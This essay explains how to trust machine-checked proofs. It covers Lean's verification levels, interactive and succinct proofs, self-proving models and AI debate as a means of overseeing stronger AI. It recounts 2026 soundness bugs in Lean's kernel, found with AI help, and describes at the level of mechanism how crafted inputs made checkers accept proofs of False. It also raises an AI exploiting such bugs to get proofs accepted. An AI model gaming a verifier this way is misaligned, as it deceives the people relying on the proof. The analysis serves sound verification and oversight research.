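A user also has to be sure that the proof reached the kernel and that the kernel checked the intended statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks when there is more reason for suspicion. It distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is a sensible precaution even if the AI system has no bad intentions.

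When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue ticks beside it. The ticks protect against an unfinished proof of that theorem and against accidental bugs in tactics. The user still has to trust every imported file, because the ticks appear even if an imported lemma uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The user also has to trust the software around the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) got the ticks to appear beside a nonsense proof by exploiting a fault in a text-handling function.

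A short command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, meaning everything it assumes without proof, including assumptions in imported files. Normally there should be at most three: a rule that equivalent statements are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule about treating related objects as equal. A hidden "sorry" or a custom axiom also appears in the list. But this check still assumes that whoever wrote the imported files was honest, because a Lean project can run its own code while Lean builds it, and that code can insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending it to the kernel.

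The tool lean4checker replays the proofs that Lean saved to disk by running them through the kernel again. This catches inserted theorems, as well as bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a very large formalization of group theory, combines a replay with a check that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The user must still trust that the saved files are well formed and that nobody has changed the notation to make the theorem look like a different one. Building the project is also risky, because malicious code could take over the computer and falsify every later check.

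To use **Comparator**, someone writes a challenge file in a trusted environment, with the theorem's statement and a "sorry" in place of the proof. The other party submits a solution. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can do, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts it. This protects against malicious proofs, and against kernel bugs that the selected kernels do not all share. In June 2026 the Lean Language Reference listed two kernels that Comparator could use, and Lean now comes with five.

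Even then, the user has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and Lean's logic, and to assume that the kernels don't all share a bug. A 1997 result cited by Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* offers some reassurance about the logic. Benjamin Werner showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

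People who say that a proof "was checked in Lean" may mean any of these levels. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena advises testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. Making strong checks easier to run would partly address this. De Moura describes a new command that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox, with an option to use all five kernels, but he says external checking does not yet scale to the largest projects.

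### Proofs that depend on the compiler

Some proofs need more calculation than the kernel can do in a reasonable time. Suppose a theorem depends on testing ten million cases. An author can tell Lean to compile the testing program into machine code, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. This method, called native evaluation, can be much faster because the kernel doesn't check any of the steps.

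The kernel is a compiled program, so every Lean proof already depends on the compiler that built it. Native evaluation adds Lean's own compiler to the trusted base. If the compiled program returns "true" where the definition gives "false", the new axiom asserting the program's result contradicts a provable fact, and anything can then be proved. This can happen even if the compiler has no bugs, because library authors can tell Lean to compile a faster version of a function in place of the original. Lean doesn't require a proof that the two versions agree, so each replacement must also be trusted.

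Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each native computation, so a theorem's list of axioms shows whether it depends on one. External checkers can't repeat these computations because they don't have Lean's compiler. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), on hardware for post-quantum cryptography, lists only the kernel as trusted for most of its core theorems, but adds the compiler for one result about a specific encryption standard. A reader who doesn't trust the compiler can set that result aside and keep the others.

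## How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Checking a long calculation step by step takes a proof checker about as much work as the original calculation took. Lean's native evaluation avoids this work by trusting a compiler. A verifier with little computing power can also avoid it, by testing the result at a few random points. The verifier may then accept a wrong answer by chance, but a few more tests can make this less likely than a hardware fault.

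### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose a company multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, A and B, and sends the customer a matrix C that it says is the product. For n × n matrices, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion here. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check such a result. The customer picks a list r of n random bits, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if the two results are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so the three products Br, A(Br) and Cr take 300 million in total.

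If C is right, the two results always match. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

$$(Dr)_i = D_{ij}\,r_j + (\text{terms without } r_j).$$

Whatever the other bits are, the two values of the bit r_j give different totals, so at most one of them gives zero. The test therefore misses a wrong C at most half the time. If each round uses fresh bits, the probability that all k rounds miss it is at most 1/2^k. Twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the original work, and miss a wrong product with probability below one in a million.

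A miss here depends only on the customer's random bits, so the rounds are independent, unlike the errors of two AI reviewers. The bound holds even if the company cheats and has unlimited computing power, as long as it can't predict r. If it knew r, it could easily choose a wrong C for which Cr equals A(Br). The more elaborate methods also depend on the prover not learning the random choices too early.

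### The sumcheck protocol

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering random questions. The lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) give the two main requirements. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct claim, and no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of convincing it of an incorrect one.

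The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum has a stated value. Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, and work modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 16 when x and y are each 0 or 1. (They are 3, 3, 4 and 6.)

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up over y, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 6.
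2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, and confirms that 6 + 10 = 16. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 4 × 5 + 6 = 26. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 10Y + 8.
4. The verifier confirms that 8 + 18 = 26, picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 10 × 7 + 8 = 78.
5. The verifier works out g(5, 7) = 70 + 5 + 3 = 78 from the formula, and accepts because the numbers match.

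Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. The message 4X + 6 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, such as 5X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 17. The two lines meet only at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier will accept the false sum. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 31 instead of the true value, 26, and the prover must justify 31 in the next round. It might send 15Y + 8, which meets the true line 10Y + 8 only at Y = 0. With the challenge 7, this gives 113, or 12 modulo 101, and the verifier rejects it because g(5, 7) is 78. The lie succeeds only if the verifier picks a point where the false and true lines meet in one of the two rounds. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101 per round, so less than 2% overall.

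The general bound follows in the same way. Let g have v variables and a degree of at most d in each, and let the arithmetic be modulo a prime p. If the claim at the start of a round is false, the true polynomial would fail the check, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. The next claim is therefore false as well, unless the verifier picks one of those points. Over v rounds,

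$$P(\text{a false claim succeeds}) \le \frac{vd}{p}.$$

With four terms, the protocol saves no work, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. If g has 30 variables and degree 2 in each, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier checks only 30 short messages and calculates g once. If p is 2^61 − 1, the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability of about 3 in 10^17.

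### From sums to whole computations

Many claims that don't look like sums can be rewritten as sums. For example, the prover might claim that the earlier puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has no solution. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of all the conditions is 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else, so its sum over all 2^100 combinations is the number of solutions. Sumcheck can show in 100 rounds that this sum is zero, if p is larger than 2^100. No known kind of short written certificate works for every such puzzle.

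Adi Shamir extended this idea in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, and proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that the problems with efficient interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. But in the puzzle, an honest prover might have to add up 2^100 terms, which no real machine could do.

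Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum made the idea practical for delegated work with a protocol now known as GKR. It treats the computation as a circuit, whose gates add or multiply in layers. Let V_i(z) be the value of gate z in layer i, where layer 0 holds the output. Then

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{b,c} \Big[\text{add}_i(z,b,c)\big(V_{i+1}(b)+V_{i+1}(c)\big) + \text{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,V_{i+1}(b)\,V_{i+1}(c)\Big],$$

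where add_i(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function mult_i does the same for multiplication. Because this is a sum, sumcheck can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about two random points of the next layer's polynomial, and one more message merges the two points into one. The verifier repeats this until it reaches the input, which it can check directly.

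For a billion gates in 100 equal layers, this takes about 4,800 rounds of sumcheck. In later versions of GKR, the prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. The verifier saves less on deep circuits, which need more rounds, and on irregular ones, where evaluating the wiring functions takes longer. Neural networks suit GKR because they have few layers and repetitive wiring. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a GKR-style system that can prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds.

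### From long proofs to short ones

An ordinary proof with a million steps may have only one wrong step, so a reader who checks three steps at random will almost certainly miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is encoded so that any attempt to prove a false statement creates inconsistencies in many places. The PCP theorem of the 1990s implies that any solution a computer can check efficiently has such an encoding, and that reading three randomly chosen bits of it gives a meaningful test. If one test had an even chance of catching a false proof, 40 independent tests would all miss it about once in a trillion times.

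A PCP is longer than the original proof, and the prover must not change it after learning which bits the verifier wants. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali showed how to solve both problems with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. The prover hashes pieces of the PCP in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash is left. It sends this 32-byte hash to the verifier before learning which bits the verifier wants. To reveal one piece out of a billion, the prover sends the piece with 30 intermediate hashes, about a kilobyte of data, and the verifier recalculates the final hash to compare it with the one it received. A prover could change its answer only by finding two pieces of data with the same hash, which should be infeasible for a good hash function.

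The verifier still has to exchange messages with the prover, so the result convinces only that verifier. The Fiat–Shamir method removes this exchange. The prover calculates each challenge itself by hashing the statement and all the messages so far, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. But a cheating prover can now keep changing its messages in private until the hashes produce a challenge that lets a false claim pass. In the small sumcheck example, where each attempt succeeds just under 2% of the time, it would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of success. Even a probability of 3 in 10^17 is uncomfortably high when someone with many computers can keep trying, so designers aim for far smaller ones. The usual security proof also assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which no actual program is.

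These steps produce a succinct proof, usually called a SNARK, for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Argument" means the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, since an unlimited one could break the cryptography. "Knowledge" means the prover must have any private input the claim refers to. STARKs are a type of SNARK that relies on hash functions and public randomness.

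Other SNARKs need a trusted setup. They turn the computation into an equation between polynomials, which the verifier tests at one secret point s. The organizers choose s in advance and publish encoded values that let provers and verifiers use s without learning it. Then they must delete s. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs by building false polynomials that satisfy the equation at that point, just as a company that knew r could fool Freivalds' test. To reduce this risk, many people can each contribute part of the secret, which stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their part.

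| Method | Prover's work | Verifier's work | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | The multiplication itself | About 3n² multiplications per round | The prover cannot predict the random bits |
| Sumcheck | Grows with the number of terms | One short check per variable and one evaluation of the polynomial | The prover cannot predict the challenges |
| GKR | Roughly proportional to the circuit, in later versions | Reading the input, plus rounds that grow with the circuit's depth | As for sumcheck; the wiring is regular |
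| STARK | Slightly more than proportional to the computation, with a large constant factor | Grows very slowly with the computation; proofs often take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes | The hash function is secure |
| SNARK with trusted setup | Similar to a STARK | Often milliseconds; proofs can be a few hundred bytes | Someone deleted their part of the secret; the cryptography is secure |

### What a valid proof certifies

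A succinct proof about a program P, a public input x and an output y establishes a statement of the form

$$\text{there is a private input } w \text{ such that } P(x, w) = y.$$

If P has no private input, the statement is P(x) = y. Either way, P may still have a bug, x may contain false data, and y may be bad advice.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes a proof of inference, which shows that a given AI model produced an output, from a proof of learning, which shows that someone trained a model with certain data and settings. Suppose a hospital pays for diagnoses from a large model and wants to be sure that the supplier has not switched to a cheaper one. A proof of inference would show that the large model produced the diagnoses, but they could still be wrong.

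The user must also know which program the proof refers to. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies GKR to language models, has a trusted registrar check a model's declared structure and publish an identifier tied to its weights. The user can then run the verifier without rerunning the model. The trusted base therefore includes both the registrar and the verifier program.

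Proof checkers similarly can't confirm that a theorem is the one its author had in mind, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) note in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT. If P is a proof checker, a succinct proof can show that P accepted a 13-million-line proof, so nobody else has to rerun the checker. Any soundness bug in the checker would still matter.

### Models that prove their own answers

A model with a high average score can still get a particular question wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to convince a verifier that each answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound, so the user never has to trust the model.

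Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model can prove this by supplying the coefficients −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so it cannot be larger than 6.

An ordinary small language model trained on this task was right 99.8% of the time, but gave no proofs. The researchers also trained models to imitate conversations in which an honest prover had convinced the verifier. These models proved their answers about 60% of the time, or more than 95% when the training examples included intermediate steps of the calculation. Nearly 99% of the answers were right in both cases, so the model trained without intermediate steps often found the right answer but couldn't prove it. A user would have to discard those answers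 or check them in some other way.

If a model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model must be right on at least β − s of the questions. The bound s holds for every question and every model, although β holds only for questions like those in the test. It is therefore much less risky for developers to reward a model for passing this check than for winning an AI reviewer's approval.

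Paradise, who worked on the project, gives a theorem in which the number of training examples needed grows with the inverse square of the failure rate, so halving the failure rate takes four times as many examples. The theorem assumes a concave training objective, which real neural networks generally don't have. The larger obstacle is that someone has to write a sound verifier for the task, and nobody has one for judging whether a legal contract is fair. Developers can train the verifier too, but it may then learn to suit one particular prover. Paradise notes that in a simple version of this game, a stable outcome guarantees a sound and complete proof system if the verifier commits to its strategy first, but not if the prover does.

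### Two provers and a human judge

In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier could calculate g(5, 7), even though the original sum used only 0 and 1, because it had a formula for g. Human judgment has no known formula. People can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody can extend their judgment to a polynomial and evaluate it at 5. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false when a computation can consult a black box, which answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. If a conclusion depends on a million separate judgments all being right, a verifier has no quick way to find a single false one.

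A second prover might be able to find it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE this way if both debaters play perfectly. This result still holds with a black box. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. For a circuit with about a million gates, one debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate. The other, Bob, names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit number and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, 23 bits in all.

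Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, but in doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments also stays constant as the task grows. To train a model to write contracts, for example, people would read only a few sentences from each debate, however long the contract was. This puts the burden on the debaters, who must write out a complete argument that people could in principle check. In everyday use, no human judges the debate. The user accepts one model's answer unless the other objects, and so has to trust that training made the second model good at objecting.

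### Flaws that neither debater can find

To avoid writing everything out, Alice can split her claim into parts, let Bob choose one to examine, and then split that part again. This creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of N. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime, so both know that Alice is wrong somewhere. But Bob would have to factor N to know where, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer. If he guesses among q ranges in each of d rounds, his chance of reaching the flaw may be only 1 in q^d. Similar arguments came up in early debate experiments.

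In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob instead gives a probability for each part of the argument, and Alice picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward grows with his error. If one of q ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being the false one. Alice then gains little, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward for false answers low and, if q is small, needs only moderately more computation than hers.

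This can also defeat correct arguments, because Bob may give low probabilities to parts that are true. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with q essential steps is much less stable, with ρ equal to q, because one wrong step breaks it. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the rest. An earlier version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are now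 among the paper's authors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with weights that depend on how much each part matters. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part, so over d rounds he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts per claim, three rounds and a ρ of 4, this bound is 1 in 64. About 290 debates would then give a 99% chance of catching her, while examining every part at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgments. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the 2025 guarantee for false answers holds only on average.

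Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgment is a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reach a similar limit in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, so they use a single prover. Their method works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, because the verifier can then check a random sample. If the conclusion would survive errors in 1% of them, the verifier needs to check on the order of a hundred, however many there are in total. They also cover the special case of a black box that behaves like a simple polynomial. A second debater is therefore not always necessary, but without one, or without a complete written argument, these methods need conclusions that don't depend on any single judgment.

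Each of these results assumes something about the judge. The basic model treats the judge's answers to the final, simple questions as true. The 2023 paper also allows answers that vary at random, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a separate bound on the human verifier's failures. Systematic mistakes are harder, and the prover-estimator paper leaves them as an open problem. If most people share a false belief about the final question in a debate, the debater who appeals to that belief will win. Repeating the debate with a new judge won't help, because that judge will probably share the belief.

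## False proofs that proof checkers accepted

In the summer of 2026, several people using AI systems showed that Lean would accept a false proof. The suggestion that debaters should prove their mathematical claims in Lean relies on this not happening. Most of these people did it by proving False, a statement from which every other statement follows in Lean and Rocq. A proof of False is convincing evidence of a soundness bug because nobody can argue that the result might be true after all.

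### The record before 2026

Rocq's developers have found about one critical bug a year on average. According to Paulson, several came from pattern matching in recursive functions, which Rocq's kernel handles itself. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had fewer soundness bugs than some other systems, and HOL Light and HOL4 fewer still.

Lean's early record was better. According to Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the whole life of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added code for large numbers, nested inductive types and projections (which take one component out of a structured value). Carneiro writes that these additions were meant to improve performance but introduced some soundness bugs. One, in 2022, involved arithmetic. He found another through his ongoing work on a correctness proof for a Lean checker that he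 wrote in Lean.

Before 2026, though, most people who sent proofs to a kernel only wanted to prove a theorem, so a short list of known bugs was weak evidence that few existed.

### Three days of searching in March

In March 2026, the researcher Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. In about 72 hours, and with tips from experts, the model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in Carneiro's checker, lean4lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel. If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a different bug, the model found about as many bugs in three days as Rocq's developers usually find in seven years.

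Stérin cautioned that the hints were not equal for all the systems, so the counts can't rank them, even though Lean's kernel seems to have done far better than Rocq's. A search given a good hint may succeed where an equally capable search without one fails, even if both kernels have the same number of bugs. The clean result for Lean's official kernel also turned out to be weak evidence that it was sound, because people began to find soundness bugs in it four months later, and at least some of these were very probably there in March.

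### Two bugs in July

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs, issue 14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It involved opaque declarations, which define constants that later proofs can use without seeing their values. The kernel still has to check each value, including that it contains no free variables, which stand for things the author has only assumed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* explains that this rule applies to definitions, theorems and opaque declarations, but that the kernel did not enforce it for opaque ones. The kernel could therefore record a result as proved when the proof still depended on an assumption.

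The bug is listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* reproduces the entry. The bug's practical importance was limited. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker had to run a malicious metaprogram, a program that builds Lean declarations and can pass them straight to the kernel, in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator, which exports a proof and checks it outside the sandbox.

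On July 25, three days after the fix came out, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody had found a counterexample. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug.

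On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to de Moura, and released a patched version the same day.

The kernel was missing a check in its code for nested inductive types. A type can have parameters, such as "number" in "list of numbers". A parameter is a phantom if none of the data in the type's values refers to it. When the kernel rewrote a nested definition as a group of simpler ones, it dropped the phantom parameters and never checked what the author had supplied for them. The kernel could therefore accept something of the wrong type, and a proof could use it to derive False.

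Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have run into this, because the software between the user and the kernel does check these arguments. An attacker had to bypass that software with a metaprogram. But the Collatz bug was more serious than Hulin's because it also worked against Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges.

Oddly, one proof exploited bugs in two separately written checkers. Someone had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, only a week before the report of the bug in Lean's kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

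### Twelve changes to the kernel

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and found more programming mistakes. The release of August 10 contained twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs. In the Lean Language Reference, the developers say how serious each problem was:

| Developers' assessment | Changes | Could the problem get past Comparator? |
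|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug or issue | 5 | Yes for 2, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda; no for 3 |
| Possible soundness issue | 1 | No |
| Not a soundness bug, or not known to be one | 2 | Not applicable |
| Extra checks, with no known bug behind them | 4 | Not applicable |

The count of twelve therefore overstates the kernel's problems. Selsam's search found three of the five soundness problems. One was in the module system, which controls what Lean files can see of each other. Another was a name clash. The kernel generates names for the simpler types it creates from a nested type, and it had not stopped users from choosing the same names.

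The third of Selsam's soundness bugs could get past Comparator. It involved universes, the numbered levels to which Lean's types belong. Statements are at the bottom level and have special rules, so the kernel must detect when a type is at that level. A level may be an expression with variables, and the kernel missed some expressions that can evaluate to the bottom level.

### Equality, proofs and memory

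Selsam soon reported three more ways to prove False, this time using OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers fixed them in a patch on August 21 and described them again in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. All three need input that someone has built for the purpose, so they matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source.

Issue 14806 was in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by calculation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The test never passes unequal expressions as equal, but it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and then treated everything in a group as equal. Its result for a and c could therefore depend on whether it had already compared each of them with b.

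This meant that the kernel's answer could change partway through a job, even though a and c really are equal. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, a function that proofs use to reason about the type case by case. The recursor has a type, which states what it takes and returns, and a rule for computing with it. A crafted input could use the changing answers to make the recursor's type and rule inconsistent, and derive False from the inconsistency. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits. The kernel now stores results only for the exact pairs it has compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the answer. It also checks the recursors it generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

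Issue 14807 was a bug in how Lean's kernel distinguishes statements from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One person might prove "there is a number below 2" with 0, and another with 1. If a program could take the number back out of the proof, two equal proofs would give different numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore bans programs from taking data out of proofs in this way, and to enforce the ban it checks whether something is a statement. When this check could not classify some malformed input, the kernel treated the input as not a statement instead of rejecting it, so the ban did not apply. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The developers had to make the fix twice because another file contained a copy of the faulty check.

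Issue 14838 was a bug in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs and for the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It kept this count in 32 bits, which can represent only about 4.3 billion values, and a count that went past the limit wrapped around. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could exploit this to produce a proof of False. The attack didn't require any flaw in the kernel's logical rules, much as Thompson's corrupted compiler could spoil a program with perfect source code. The runtime now freezes an object's count once it overflows.

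The August 21 patch also addressed bugs in GMP, the library that the kernel uses for large integers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2. Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or newer. The kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit. The limit is partly meant to keep calculations within the range where GMP has had plenty of use.

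Between July 22 and August 21, Lean's developers fixed a total of eight faults that they classed as soundness bugs or issues, not counting the problems with GMP. The eight do not include the fault behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Ilunga published in September, because that proof exploited a text-handling function outside the kernel.

### Changes since September

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* lists further Lean releases on September 24, October 12 and November 16. In an account of the kernel work from mid-October, de Moura mentions no new proof of False and mostly describes a redesign. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the kernel, and Breitner reviews the changes. Breitner also makes the same changes in con-leche, a kernel with a consistency proof, and updates the proof to match. If a change made the logic inconsistent, the proof could not be completed.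 This is a sensible precaution, because a redesign can easily introduce bugs.

The redesign may also remove the weakness behind issue 14806. On December 3, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that the latest test build of Lean seemed to have a transitive equality test, meaning that if it confirms a = b and b = c, it also confirms a = c. The poster added "I think!", so the claim needs confirmation. With such a test, the old method of grouping equal expressions would have been safe from this problem.

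### Whether any accepted theorem was wrong

The false results in de Moura's postmortem on the Collatz bug and in the release notes on these fixes are demonstrations, such as the Collatz disproof and the proofs of False. None of these documents names an established theorem that turned out to depend on a soundness bug.

Con-leche also provides more direct evidence, because it can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main 2.5-million-line mathematical library. De Moura reports that this takes about 100 seconds. If a bug in the official kernel had let a false theorem into Mathlib, con-leche should reject its proof, unless con-leche's own compiler or runtime also failed. External checkers can't yet handle the largest Lean projects, so this evidence doesn't cover them.

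The invented example of a checker with a 0.1% chance of a serious bug assumed that the bug would remove the support for all 1,000 proofs at once. In a sense this happened to Lean in July, but the loss was brief. A soundness bug makes a proof worthless only if the proof uses it, and rerunning the proofs through a corrected kernel shows which ones do. Lean projects can do this because they keep their proofs in a form that a computer can check again, whereas somebody has to reread every paper that a careless referee approved.

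Many famous formal proofs also had some protection from checker bugs because mathematicians already accepted the theorems. Hales's list of formalized results includes the Feit–Thompson theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, both accepted long before anyone formalized them. A kernel bug could have invalidated the formal proofs but would hardly have made the theorems false. New results from AI systems may lack this protection if the formal proof is the main reason to believe them. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people quickly turned to con-leche to check it.

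Still, the alternative to a kernel with bugs is usually a paper that no kernel has checked. Xena reports that three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October were retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. This is thin evidence for the value of Lean, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code. If retractions were unrelated to Lean, there would still be a 17% chance that all three lacked Lean code, and a higher chance if they all shared the same error. But the retractions do show that ordinary errors get into papers without any attacker.

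The need for deliberately built input is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proof, because it might produce such input while searching for anything the kernel accepts. Breitner wrote in December that this was still a theoretical concern. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, and he dismissed apparent examples as publicity stunts. But the models clearly can find such bugs when asked, so the safety of AI-written proofs now depends partly on what the models are trying to do.

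### Weak kernels or old bugs

One explanation for the surge is that kernels were always weaker than people believed. Paulson blames the decision to put so much into them, and the evidence from 2026 partly supports him. Several of the problems were in the additions that Carneiro had linked to earlier bugs. Kumar's phantom parameters and the name clash were in nested types, issue 14807 affected projections, and the GMP problem involved large numbers. But a smaller kernel might not have prevented all of the problems. The memory fault was in the runtime, and Hulin's bug was a missing check for free variables, which even a small kernel must handle correctly.

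Another explanation is that AI systems are clearing out bugs that had been there for years. Breitner says that people found very few soundness bugs before 2026, and that the models then became very good at finding them. He calls the result a "short spike", which also affected other proof assistants. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all used AI systems and found bugs within about a month. It is unlikely that Lean's developers happened to become careless at the same time.

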